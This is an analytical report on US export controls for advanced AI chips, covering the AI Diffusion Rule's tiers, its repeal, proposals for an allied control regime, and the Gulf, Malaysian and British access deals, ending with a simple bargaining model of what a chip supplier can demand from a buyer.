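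In 2024 more countries, including France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and Norway, introduced or tightened national controls, mostly on quantum computing and advanced chips. In September the United States gave them a reason to align their controls with its own. BIS issued controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor technology and industrial 3D printing, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) had adopted such controls or announced that they would. The exception covers 24 technologies, but not every country qualifies for all of them.

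Washington made similar offers to Switzerland, Singapore and others one at a time in the 1980s, but in 2024 it published a single offer. This arrangement, which officials call "Wassenaar minus one", is the closest thing to a modern successor to COCOM. Its members agree on what to control, but each decides which sales to license, so a machine that one government refuses to license may be available from another.

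The September 2024 rule does not cover finished AI chips. The United States needed allies to restrict chipmaking machines because allied companies make many of them. It needed allies much less for AI chips, since American companies design the best ones and the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to those chips when a Taiwanese factory makes them. Because the United States could already control these chips alone, it had little reason to give other governments a vote on them.

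### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took this unilateral approach furthest. The United States alone set the terms on which every other country could buy advanced AI chips, and it sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier had 18 members besides the United States: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and 12 countries in Western and Northern Europe. Their companies could import as many chips as they liked. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Officials would refuse licences for exports to this tier by default. All other countries were in the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

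A middle-tier country had a total allocation of 790 million TPP to last until the end of 2027, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts to 49,901 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave Washington satisfactory national security commitments could get up to twice as much, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Companies could also import chips in three ways that did not count towards the allocation.

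| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent | Counts towards the country's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 49,901 per country to the end of 2027 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, after a government agreement | Up to 99,802 per country | Yes |
| Small orders without a licence | About 1,700 per company per year | No |
| Approved company from a middle-tier country | Year-end totals of about 100,000 in 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 | No |
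| Approved company from the United States or a top-tier ally | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | No |

Companies in the last row had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier, and American ones had to keep at least half in the United States. To be approved, they had to meet 19 requirements in areas such as cybersecurity, staff vetting and reporting. Middle-tier companies also had to show that they were making their supply chains less dependent on China, which was costly for the many that used Chinese networking equipment. The rule therefore pushed companies as well as governments to move away from China.

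Under the limits, if one Malaysian company had received a licence for 30,000 H100s and a second had then applied for 40,000, only 19,901 would have remained in the country's allocation. BIS would normally have refused the rest of the second order. If the Malaysian government had first signed an agreement that doubled the allocation, it would have covered both orders and left 29,802 chips. The second company could also have sought approved status and imported its chips outside the allocation. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia without using any of the country's allocation.

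These limits were tight for a country with Malaysia's plans. CSIS put the price of a basic allocation at about $1.25 billion, while the Malaysian conglomerate YTL had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build AI facilities and cloud services. Malaysia's data centre capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. But ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was expected to lease 628 of those megawatts, the kind of access that worried Washington.

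The rule capped computing power, so a country buying Nvidia's newer GB300s instead of H100s would have got fewer chips but the same amount of computation. CSIS also objected that the caps would shrink, because 50,000 H100s equalled only about 13,200 GB300s, but this overstates the problem. Countries under a cap would still have fallen behind those without one, whose data centres could keep growing.

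### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that advanced models could be misused, citing intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits if trusted companies ran AI securely. The rule was meant to spread chips widely while keeping the largest clusters of them in the United States and allied countries.

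Smuggling was also a practical reason for controls to cover the whole world. The 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia were partly meant to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China, but smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment analysts expected it to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America, if Washington only added the latest smuggling locations to its list. A worldwide limit would leave smugglers fewer countries to move to and fewer spare chips to buy.

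*Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, inferred that the rule had a further aim: to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure and standards before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. If so, the rule had the same political purpose as the later access deals, but it published its terms in advance, which would have helped some buyers. Companies in the Gulf had needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the UAE had spent months negotiating over a partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Under the rule, they could have bought small quantities without a licence and applied for larger ones under known conditions.

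### Objections from partners and industry

India, Israel and Poland complained about being placed in the middle tier. Poland and the Baltic states were put there even though they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely within the EU. CSIS suggests that Washington considered how well countries enforced export controls as well as how friendly they were. Judging countries on enforcement is a reasonable way to prevent diversion, but it meant telling close allies that the United States did not trust their customs services.

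A middle-tier country could also negotiate a larger allocation, but the rule described no way for it to reach the top tier, however much it changed its policies. This was odd for a scheme meant to reward cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment analysts, who favoured keeping the tiers, wanted Washington to say openly that promotion was possible. They would also have put the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland in the top tier.

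The immediate loss to most countries would have been modest, since most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips. Defenders of the rule could also argue that few middle-tier countries were likely to train leading models. CSIS objected that telling a country it is unlikely to succeed is very different from forbidding it to try. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the rule as the beginnings of a world order in which a small group of countries dominated the rest.

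The software company Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the AI Diffusion Rule's 7% limit. An Oracle executive published a series of blog posts against the rule. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule. They warned that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

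CSIS judged that Huawei was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term. It thought a slower drift was more likely, with middle-tier countries jointly building a modest set of their own AI technologies. The rule might even have encouraged this drift, because it controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations but exempted models whose weights were public. Countries that wanted to avoid American controls would have had a reason to use open models, and China was the largest contributor of those.

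### Eighteen months in limbo

In May 2025 BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. It told its staff not to enforce the existing rule but did not repeal it. BIS wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF of the announcement it wrote that it had "initiated" one. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department replied that it had only begun a process and explained how it would use its discretion.

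Because of the delay, exporters could not tell whether some older requirements that the Diffusion Rule had restated had lapsed with it. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that a 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies remained in force, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

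BIS had by then tried and abandoned a replacement. On 26 February 2026 it sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, and on 13 March the office announced that the draft had been withdrawn, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, drawing on Reuters, reports that orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval. Buyers of more would have needed advance permission and had to accept American inspections. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have needed its government to negotiate security assurances with Washington, and would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

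The draft was more generous than the Diffusion Rule on chip numbers, with a top threshold of 200,000 GB300s, about 15 times a middle-tier country's basic allocation under that rule. But it would have applied to buyers in Europe as well as in Asia and the Middle East, including allies whom the Diffusion Rule had exempted. Its investment demand had little to do with where chips might end up. The demand followed the licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent in those countries. Applying such a condition generally would have roughly doubled the cost of a large project. An American official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage.

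BIS formally repealed the old scheme on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access and diversion. The rule removed the quotas and most of the exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one exception, which lets companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive chips for development and manufacturing. The scheme still had no worldwide successor 18 months after BIS had promised one.

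### Proposals for a new COCOM

Calls for a new regime have continued. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* followed the first American chip controls, and Bhandari's *COCOM 2.0* (2024) explored a regime modelled on the original. These plans all face the objection that the allies do not see China as the United States does. Lewis argues in the CEPA commentary that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that Washington's apparent willingness to accommodate Moscow has made Europeans suspicious. He also thinks Europe has its own reasons to restrict China's access to technology, because Chinese exports could destroy European industries. European and American interests therefore overlap, but the two sides still do not agree on which sales are dangerous.

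Allies also have to consider retaliation from China. In September 2025, partly under American pressure, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, which makes older kinds of chips. China retaliated against the company, and the shortages that followed stopped production at Honda factories in Mexico, according to CSIS.

Wolf and Weinstein (2022) set out the most detailed plan for a new regime a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The allies had just changed their laws to restrict exports of ordinary commercial goods to Russia, which they had long said they could not do. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to turn that cooperation into a permanent regime of "techno-democracies". Members would first put their Russia controls into a common document. They would then agree on controls for military users in arms-embargoed countries, and leave China's drive for economic dominance in key technologies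 until later. Members would trade more freely with each other, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to members' exports.

The early steps avoid the disagreement over China, since allies can refuse to equip its army without agreeing on how to treat its economy. The last step does not avoid that disagreement, and Wolf and Weinstein accept that few issues are as clear as an invasion. Members would also need legal power to impose controls on particular countries, which most allies still lacked for China when CSIS surveyed their laws after the second Trump administration took office. But the promised exemption from American extraterritorial rules is a real incentive, especially for the Netherlands.

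Other specialists would build on the 2024 licence exception, and CSIS reports that many see such exceptions as the future of export controls. This approach suits differing interests best because each government writes its own list and none has to name China as the target, which European experts fear would provoke Beijing. But it works only where the allies already agree, and it does not settle what happens when one of them wants to sell a listed machine to a Chinese factory.

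Rogowsky proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" based on the G7 group of rich democracies, with common lists, shared licensing data and joint efforts to bring in other countries. Sharing data would let a government see when another was about to approve a sale that it had refused, but would not make the other government stop. The G7 also leaves out the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, without which no control on chipmaking would work for long. Some experts cited by CSIS would therefore prefer a similar small group that includes key technology countries.

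The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is the proposal closest to becoming law, and it relies on pressure. It would give allies 150 days to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing comparable to the American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies' equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The deadline is much shorter than the almost three years it took to negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement.

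The bill can work without the allies sharing Washington's view of China, but only if they put up with being overruled, and they have objected strongly. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) also reported the Dutch view that the bill went too far. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls, not impose them on each other, and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". Sjoerdsma's immediate aim was to get the bill removed from the annual US defence bill, because he thought its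 inclusion there had made it much more likely to pass.

The United States has weakened its case for allied export controls by allowing more chip sales to China. In August 2025 it approved sales there of two AI chips, one from Nvidia and one from AMD, in return for 15% of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing policy for certain chips. If Lisa Martin is right that allies follow a leader who bears real costs, US allies now have less reason to follow. Under the MATCH Act, ASML could lose Chinese customers that Nvidia was still allowed to supply.

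## What a bilateral access deal contains

Because there is no common regime or worldwide rule, a country that wants American AI chips in large numbers has to negotiate its own deal with the United States unless it is a close ally. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have done so. Neither they nor the United States has published the full agreements. Outsiders know the terms from press releases, anonymous officials, company announcements and one detailed regulation, the UAE rule of July 2026.

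### How a promise becomes a shipment

The UAE's deal has gone furthest. On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus was to have the capacity to draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, starting with one. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help run it.

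The plan was based on a framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The public summary, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), is a few sentences long. The United States would help with the first gigawatt, subject to American security standards. Both governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and a working group would form within 30 days to carry out the framework and check progress.

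The announcement and the framework did not authorise any chip exports. As far as the public record shows, they were political commitments that either government could drop without breaking a law. Reports in October 2025 described licences for American customers in the UAE, but the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) noted that clear public details were lacking. G42 got permission on 19 November, six months after the summit. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chip at the time.

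An export licence legally binds the exporter, and its conditions also apply to the buyer. But BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. The regulation of July 2026, which came 14 months after the summit, is more durable because it applies to every exporter and stays in place until BIS issues another. Still, BIS wrote it without advance notice or public comment, and could undo it the same way.

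Contracts, construction and deliveries follow the legal steps. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, finished the two buildings that will house this capacity and began commissioning, the testing before normal use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). It was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another of the emirates (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Construction is close to the promised schedule, although the finished buildings may not have their chips yet.

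Saudi Arabia completed its agreements much faster. During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two governments concluded an AI memorandum of understanding. It gives the kingdom access to American systems while protecting the technology from "foreign influence", according to White House wording quoted by AGSI. Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025) dates the announcement to late on 18 November. The two foreign ministers also signed a Strategic AI Partnership, which covers the supply of advanced chips, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US say Strategic AI Partnership includes advanced semiconductor supply* (2025). Humain's approval followed on 19 November.

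### Quantity and period

The best-known figure in the UAE deal, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, has never been official. In May 2025 two sources told Reuters that a draft would let the country import that many annually from 2025 until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). The total would be 1.5 million chips by the end of 2027 or 3 million by the end of 2030. Negotiations were continuing at the time, and one source said opposition was growing inside the US government.

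The 35,000 chips that G42 received permission to buy are a small fraction of that, but they are still more than two and a half times what the whole UAE could have imported under the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary licences without a government agreement.

The computing power a chip limit allows depends on the unit as well as the number. The approvals for G42 and Humain are in GB300 equivalents, so a company that chose a more powerful chip would get fewer of them. Qatar's limit, announced in November 2026, is a count of "advanced chips". If it works as announced, Qatar can get more computing power from the same allowance by waiting for a newer model. The UAE negotiators faced this problem in 2025 and left the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group. The Diffusion Rule avoided the problem by capping total processing performance.

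All of these figures are ceilings. Nvidia has no duty to supply the chips, and the buyer has no duty to order them.

### Recipients and operators

In the UAE draft, G42 would have received 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year. American companies with data centres in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would have shared the rest. Qatar's deal has a similar split, but the local company gets a third.

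The split gives Washington some control over the chips after delivery. An American operator must obey American law wherever its data centre is, and the US government can order it to cut off a customer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed in May 2025 that American companies would operate the UAE's data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. His department said the campus's computing power was reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so the campus may do much of its work for customers in other countries.

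In the UAE and Saudi deals, the local company is hard to separate from the government, so a condition on the company is in practice a condition on part of the state. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and ruling family hold stakes in G42, alongside the American private equity firm Silver Lake. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also spoke for the Emirati side when the campus was unveiled. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain.

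A local company can also host American users. In October 2026 the Saudi company Humain announced an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, of which 50 megawatts, or about 60%, were for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A deal's headline split between local and American operators can therefore differ substantially from the split between users.

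### Security and customer checks

Officials have said what the security terms cover but have not published them. The Qatar deal covers physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, and the Commerce Department said earlier deals in the region had similar requirements. Physical security means controlling who enters the building and accounting for the servers, so that nobody can remove chips and resell them. Remote security means controlling who can log in, including the engineers who administer the system from elsewhere. A customer check should establish who is renting the computing power, who owns that customer and what the work is for.

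It is not known how strict these terms are. People familiar with the approvals for G42 and Humain would not describe the security conditions to Hawkins (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*). The Commerce Department said when it announced the approvals that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still undecided.

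Earlier American schemes were more transparent. In October 2024 BIS created a pre-approval programme for foreign data centres, which let exporters ship to an approved centre under one general authorisation instead of many licences. The host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The Diffusion Rule set 19 requirements for approved companies. Buyers could read either set of conditions before deciding whether to apply, but Qatar's neighbours cannot see the terms Qatar accepted.

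The UAE has since had to plan for attacks on its data centres, which customer checks cannot prevent. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE began replacing its single Abu Dhabi campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Dispersal protects against missiles, but it also gives inspectors more buildings to visit.

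### Chinese users and equipment

The clearest limits on Chinese users are in general US regulations, which apply whether or not a country has a deal. For example, under an older requirement that BIS (2026) confirmed in May, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh needs its own licence even if Humain already has one.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers renting chips. Its threshold for each data centre is equivalent to about 200 GB300s, less than 1% of the chips that G42 received permission to buy in 2025. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share work, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading Chinese customers across such sites. A dispersed Emirati campus could be counted this way.

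The official statements on the Gulf deals contain no ban on Chinese networking gear comparable to the supply-chain condition in the Diffusion Rule. The closest commitment is the UAE's broad promise to "further align their national security regulations with the United States", which the White House announced in May 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. How much this requires of the UAE depends on the unpublished text.

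### Investment in return

The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. The draft that Reuters described would have required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built at home. Later reports on the Gulf licences described a dollar-for-dollar requirement.

These versions would cost the UAE different amounts. If it built the full 5 gigawatts at home, matching by power would require 5 gigawatts in the United States, whatever the price. Matching by spending would require less capacity there if building costs were higher. The White House wording is the easiest to satisfy, because financing counts. An Emirati fund could meet some of the UAE's commitment by investing in an American data centre that other investors would have funded anyway.

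The sums in the other deals are less closely tied to chips. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) refers to $600 billion of Saudi investment commitments from Trump's visit in May. When the Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal, it cited a May 2025 economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion" and a $2.4 billion US trade surplus with Qatar in 2025. It did not mention building a data centre in America for each one in Qatar. Pledges of this kind cover whole economies over many years, and the published statements do not show how many chips would be withheld if the money did not arrive.

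### What happens on breach

The published terms of the Gulf deals set no penalty for a government that breaks its side. Washington would have to use its ordinary powers, such as refusing further licences, revoking existing ones, removing a company from an approved list or adding it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. A person who wilfully breaks export law faces up to 20 years in prison, but American prosecutors would first need the offender in custody.

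These powers are strongest while deliveries are still to come. A country that has received 50,000 of 300,000 chips has a reason to keep its promises, but that reason weakens as the remaining chips arrive. The main things left to withhold are then repairs, software support and the next generation of chips.

The buyer has less protection if the United States changes its policy. The public statements mention no arbitration and no compensation for cancelled licences, so the Gulf states' main means of retaliation is to withhold investment. A state that pays for data centres in America before its own chips arrive therefore gives up leverage early, while waiting for the chips would require Washington to give up its leverage first.

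### The Qatar deal in numbers

The U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) is dated 23 November ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the department's current term for AI). Under the deal the department has agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028:

- up to 100,000, or 33%, for QAI, the national AI company
- up to 200,000, or 67%, for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate

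An agreement to authorise exports is a promise to grant licences. Qatar remains in country group D, so exporters will need those licences, or a special rule like the UAE's, before they can ship there. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) describes an agreement and a memorandum of understanding, signed in Washington, that together cover AI and critical minerals. The Commerce Department did not attach either text to its announcement.

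Humain's expansion gives a rough idea of how much electricity Qatar would need. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the 84 megawatts at about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. This is much more than the 1.4 kilowatts that a GB300 draws at full load, because a data centre also has to power other processors, networking and cooling. At 3.1 kilowatts a chip:

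- QAI's 100,000 chips would need about 310 megawatts
- the 200,000 in American-run centres would need about 620 megawatts
- the full 300,000 would need about 930 megawatts

The estimate assumes that Qatar uses its full allowance, runs all the chips at once and buys a mix of chips similar to Humain's. If they were all GB300s, the chips alone would draw about 420 megawatts, which is the minimum for the total. A larger share of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would probably raise the total.

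Qatar would therefore need to build nearly as much capacity as the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus in about 25 months. G42 took 19 months after the campus was unveiled to finish buildings for 200 megawatts. At that pace, Qatar would have room for about 85,000 chips by the end of 2028. Several American companies building at once could go faster, but construction may still limit Qatar's chips more than the licence does.

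The table compares Qatar with its neighbours. It lists separately what governments and companies have announced, what Washington has approved, and what is built or working.

| Country | Announced or reported | Approved by Washington | Built or in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus; 500,000 chips a year in a 2025 draft | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no numerical limit for listed recipients since July 2026 | Buildings for 200 MW, in commissioning in December 2026 |
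| Saudi Arabia | Humain projects totalling about 3.5 GW; a further 84 MW with Nvidia | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 | AMD systems in service by August 2026 |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Licences promised in November 2026 | None reported |

The gap between announced capacity and approved chips is widest in Saudi Arabia. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a Humain project with AMD and Cisco that would grow from 100 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, a 2-gigawatt cluster with the American company Luma AI, and 500 megawatts with Nvidia. At Humain's ratio of chips to power, these projects would hold more than a million chips. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved in 2025 would use about 110 megawatts. Some chips have been delivered. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports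 that AMD's chips were serving Humain's customers by August 2026.

News reports often blur these categories. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) combines a government-negotiated ceiling of 300,000 chips for Qatar with a commercial plan by Nvidia's partners to use more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 10 July 2026 is the only detailed legal text from any of the Gulf deals. It changed the legal position of a whole country, mostly for goods other than AI chips. The November 2025 approvals, which the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had described as a regulatory precedent, were decisions about two companies.

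The UAE's move from groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict goods related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles, to A:5 made many more licence exceptions available. Before the change, for example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati arms fair. The most valuable addition is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers military items, some satellites, and equipment for uses such as oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. Other A:5 countries can use STA generally, but in the UAE only approved organisations can.

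The UAE's move from Country Group D:4 to A:5 would have freed every buyer in the country from the AI chip licence requirement, which BIS was enforcing in D:4 but not in A:5. BIS therefore named the UAE in the chip rules and kept the requirement for all recipients except those on a new list.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA for other goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
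| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Everyone else | No | No |

The final recipient and all the end users must be on the list, but a distributor who handles the chips on the way need not be. An exporter can ship to Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary, or to the defence ministry, without applying to BIS for a licence. It needs a licence to ship to a state-owned oil company, because the approval for government agencies does not extend to state corporations or contractors. It also needs one to ship to MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, but BIS has promised to look favourably on applications that involve MGX.

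A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS must notify the company within five more days. The deadline helps foreign buyers used to waiting months. But the criteria are loose, because BIS weighs American security and foreign policy interests case by case, along with the company's record of compliance.

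The listed companies still have to obey controls on particular uses and users. BIS placed the remote-access restriction of November 2026 in the same part of the regulations as those controls, and under the July rule, approval does not override that part. A listed company that rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers should therefore need a licence like anyone else.

G42 and Core42, a related cloud company, have the least secure position. Their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In the introduction to the rule, BIS says that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply again to keep their status. If they miss the deadline, they would lose automatic permission to buy chips but would not be banned from buying them.

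BIS does not define "US company" in the rule. Moving the legal headquarters to the United States might be enough, or the US government might expect American owners to take control. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so if only the headquarters moved, the company would be more directly subject to American law but Emirati leaders would keep their influence over it. If American owners took control, the UAE would have given up its national AI company in return for chips. No other published term in a Gulf deal requires anything comparable, and the listings of the eight American companies do not expire.

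### Memoranda with countries that already have chips

Britain, Japan and South Korea do not need a chip quota. All three are in A:5 and were in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. In 2025 each signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States, a memorandum on joint work in AI and other fields. Britain's, signed in September during Trump's state visit, also covers civil nuclear power and quantum technology. Japan and South Korea signed theirs in late October, and both include sections on promoting AI exports and protecting sensitive technology.

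These texts are public, unlike the Gulf agreements, and they require much less. The British memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, and the governments promise mainly to cooperate on research, standards and investment, with no requirement to count chips or screen customers.

A memorandum can still give Washington some leverage. The memorandum with Britain ties its operation to progress on a wider trade deal, and in December 2025 American officials paused work under it over trade disagreements, not over Britain's China policy or leaked technology. Britain kept its access to chips throughout, so the pause threatened only cooperation that it would have found useful.

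### Export controls in a trade agreement

In October 2025, Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. The published text contains more explicit foreign policy commitments than anything public from the Gulf. Malaysia agreed to cooperate on export controls, to align with controls that the United States imposes alone, and to keep its companies from backfilling, which means supplying goods that the controls stop others from selling. If the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons, Malaysia is to adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so, within the limits of its own law.

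The agreement also lets the United States end the deal and restore its earlier tariff if Malaysia makes a new trade agreement with a country that threatens essential American interests and consultations fail. The public record of the Gulf deals contains no such breach clause. However, Malaysia's reward was mostly tariff treatment and did not include a guaranteed supply of chips.

It is doubtful whether these clauses bind Malaysia today. The agreement was to take effect only after both sides had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of the threat that had led Malaysia to negotiate. The clauses are better evidence of what Washington wanted from a partner than of Malaysia's current obligations.

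Malaysia's promise to follow American export controls did not protect it from the licence requirement of November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that the country presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. A country that makes such a promise evidently also needs to convince the United States that it can enforce the controls.

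### The American AI Exports Program

The third variant starts with sellers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on exporting the "American AI technology stack", which covers everything from chips to finished applications. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said the aim was to get "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack", in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

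The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from groups of companies. A proposal must offer a full package:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for fields such as health, education or farming

A proposed package must name the target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The Commerce Department selects packages in consultation with other departments, and the government can then support them with loans, loan guarantees, technical help and diplomacy.

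Selection does not replace an export licence, so a group selling a package in Malaysia would still have to satisfy the chip rules of November 2026. The order does not require the buyer's government to invest in America or change its policies, although diplomats could make such demands while promoting a sale.

For the buyer, a package can be cheaper and easier than assembling a system from many suppliers, especially if it comes with an American loan. It can also create more dependence than a shipment of chips would. A country that owns its chips can run whatever model it likes on them. But if it has also put its hospital records and school software on an American cloud, changing supplier means moving those too.

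## When access can buy alignment

The Gulf states, Malaysia and Britain gave very different things in return for their agreements with the United States. How much Washington can ask of a buyer depends on what access is worth to that buyer and what it could get without a deal. A simple model with one supplier and one buyer makes this precise and helps explain why the supplier's leverage can weaken once the chips arrive.

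### The most a buyer will give

Let *a* be the value of access to the buyer's government after paying for the chips, and *c* the cost to it of the concessions it makes. Let *o* be its outside option, the best result it can get if it refuses the deal. The buyer accepts if

*a* − *c* ≥ *o*

so the most the supplier can extract is *a* − *o*.

Suppose access is worth 10 to the buyer, in arbitrary units, and that without a deal it could get by with older chips and some rented computing, worth 4. It will give up as much as 6 in concessions to get access. Giving up 5 would leave it with 5, which is better than the 4 it would have without a deal, but giving up 7 would leave it with 3, so it would do better to refuse.

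The supplier can get at most six, and will often get less. American companies want the sale too, so the buyer can also threaten to walk away.

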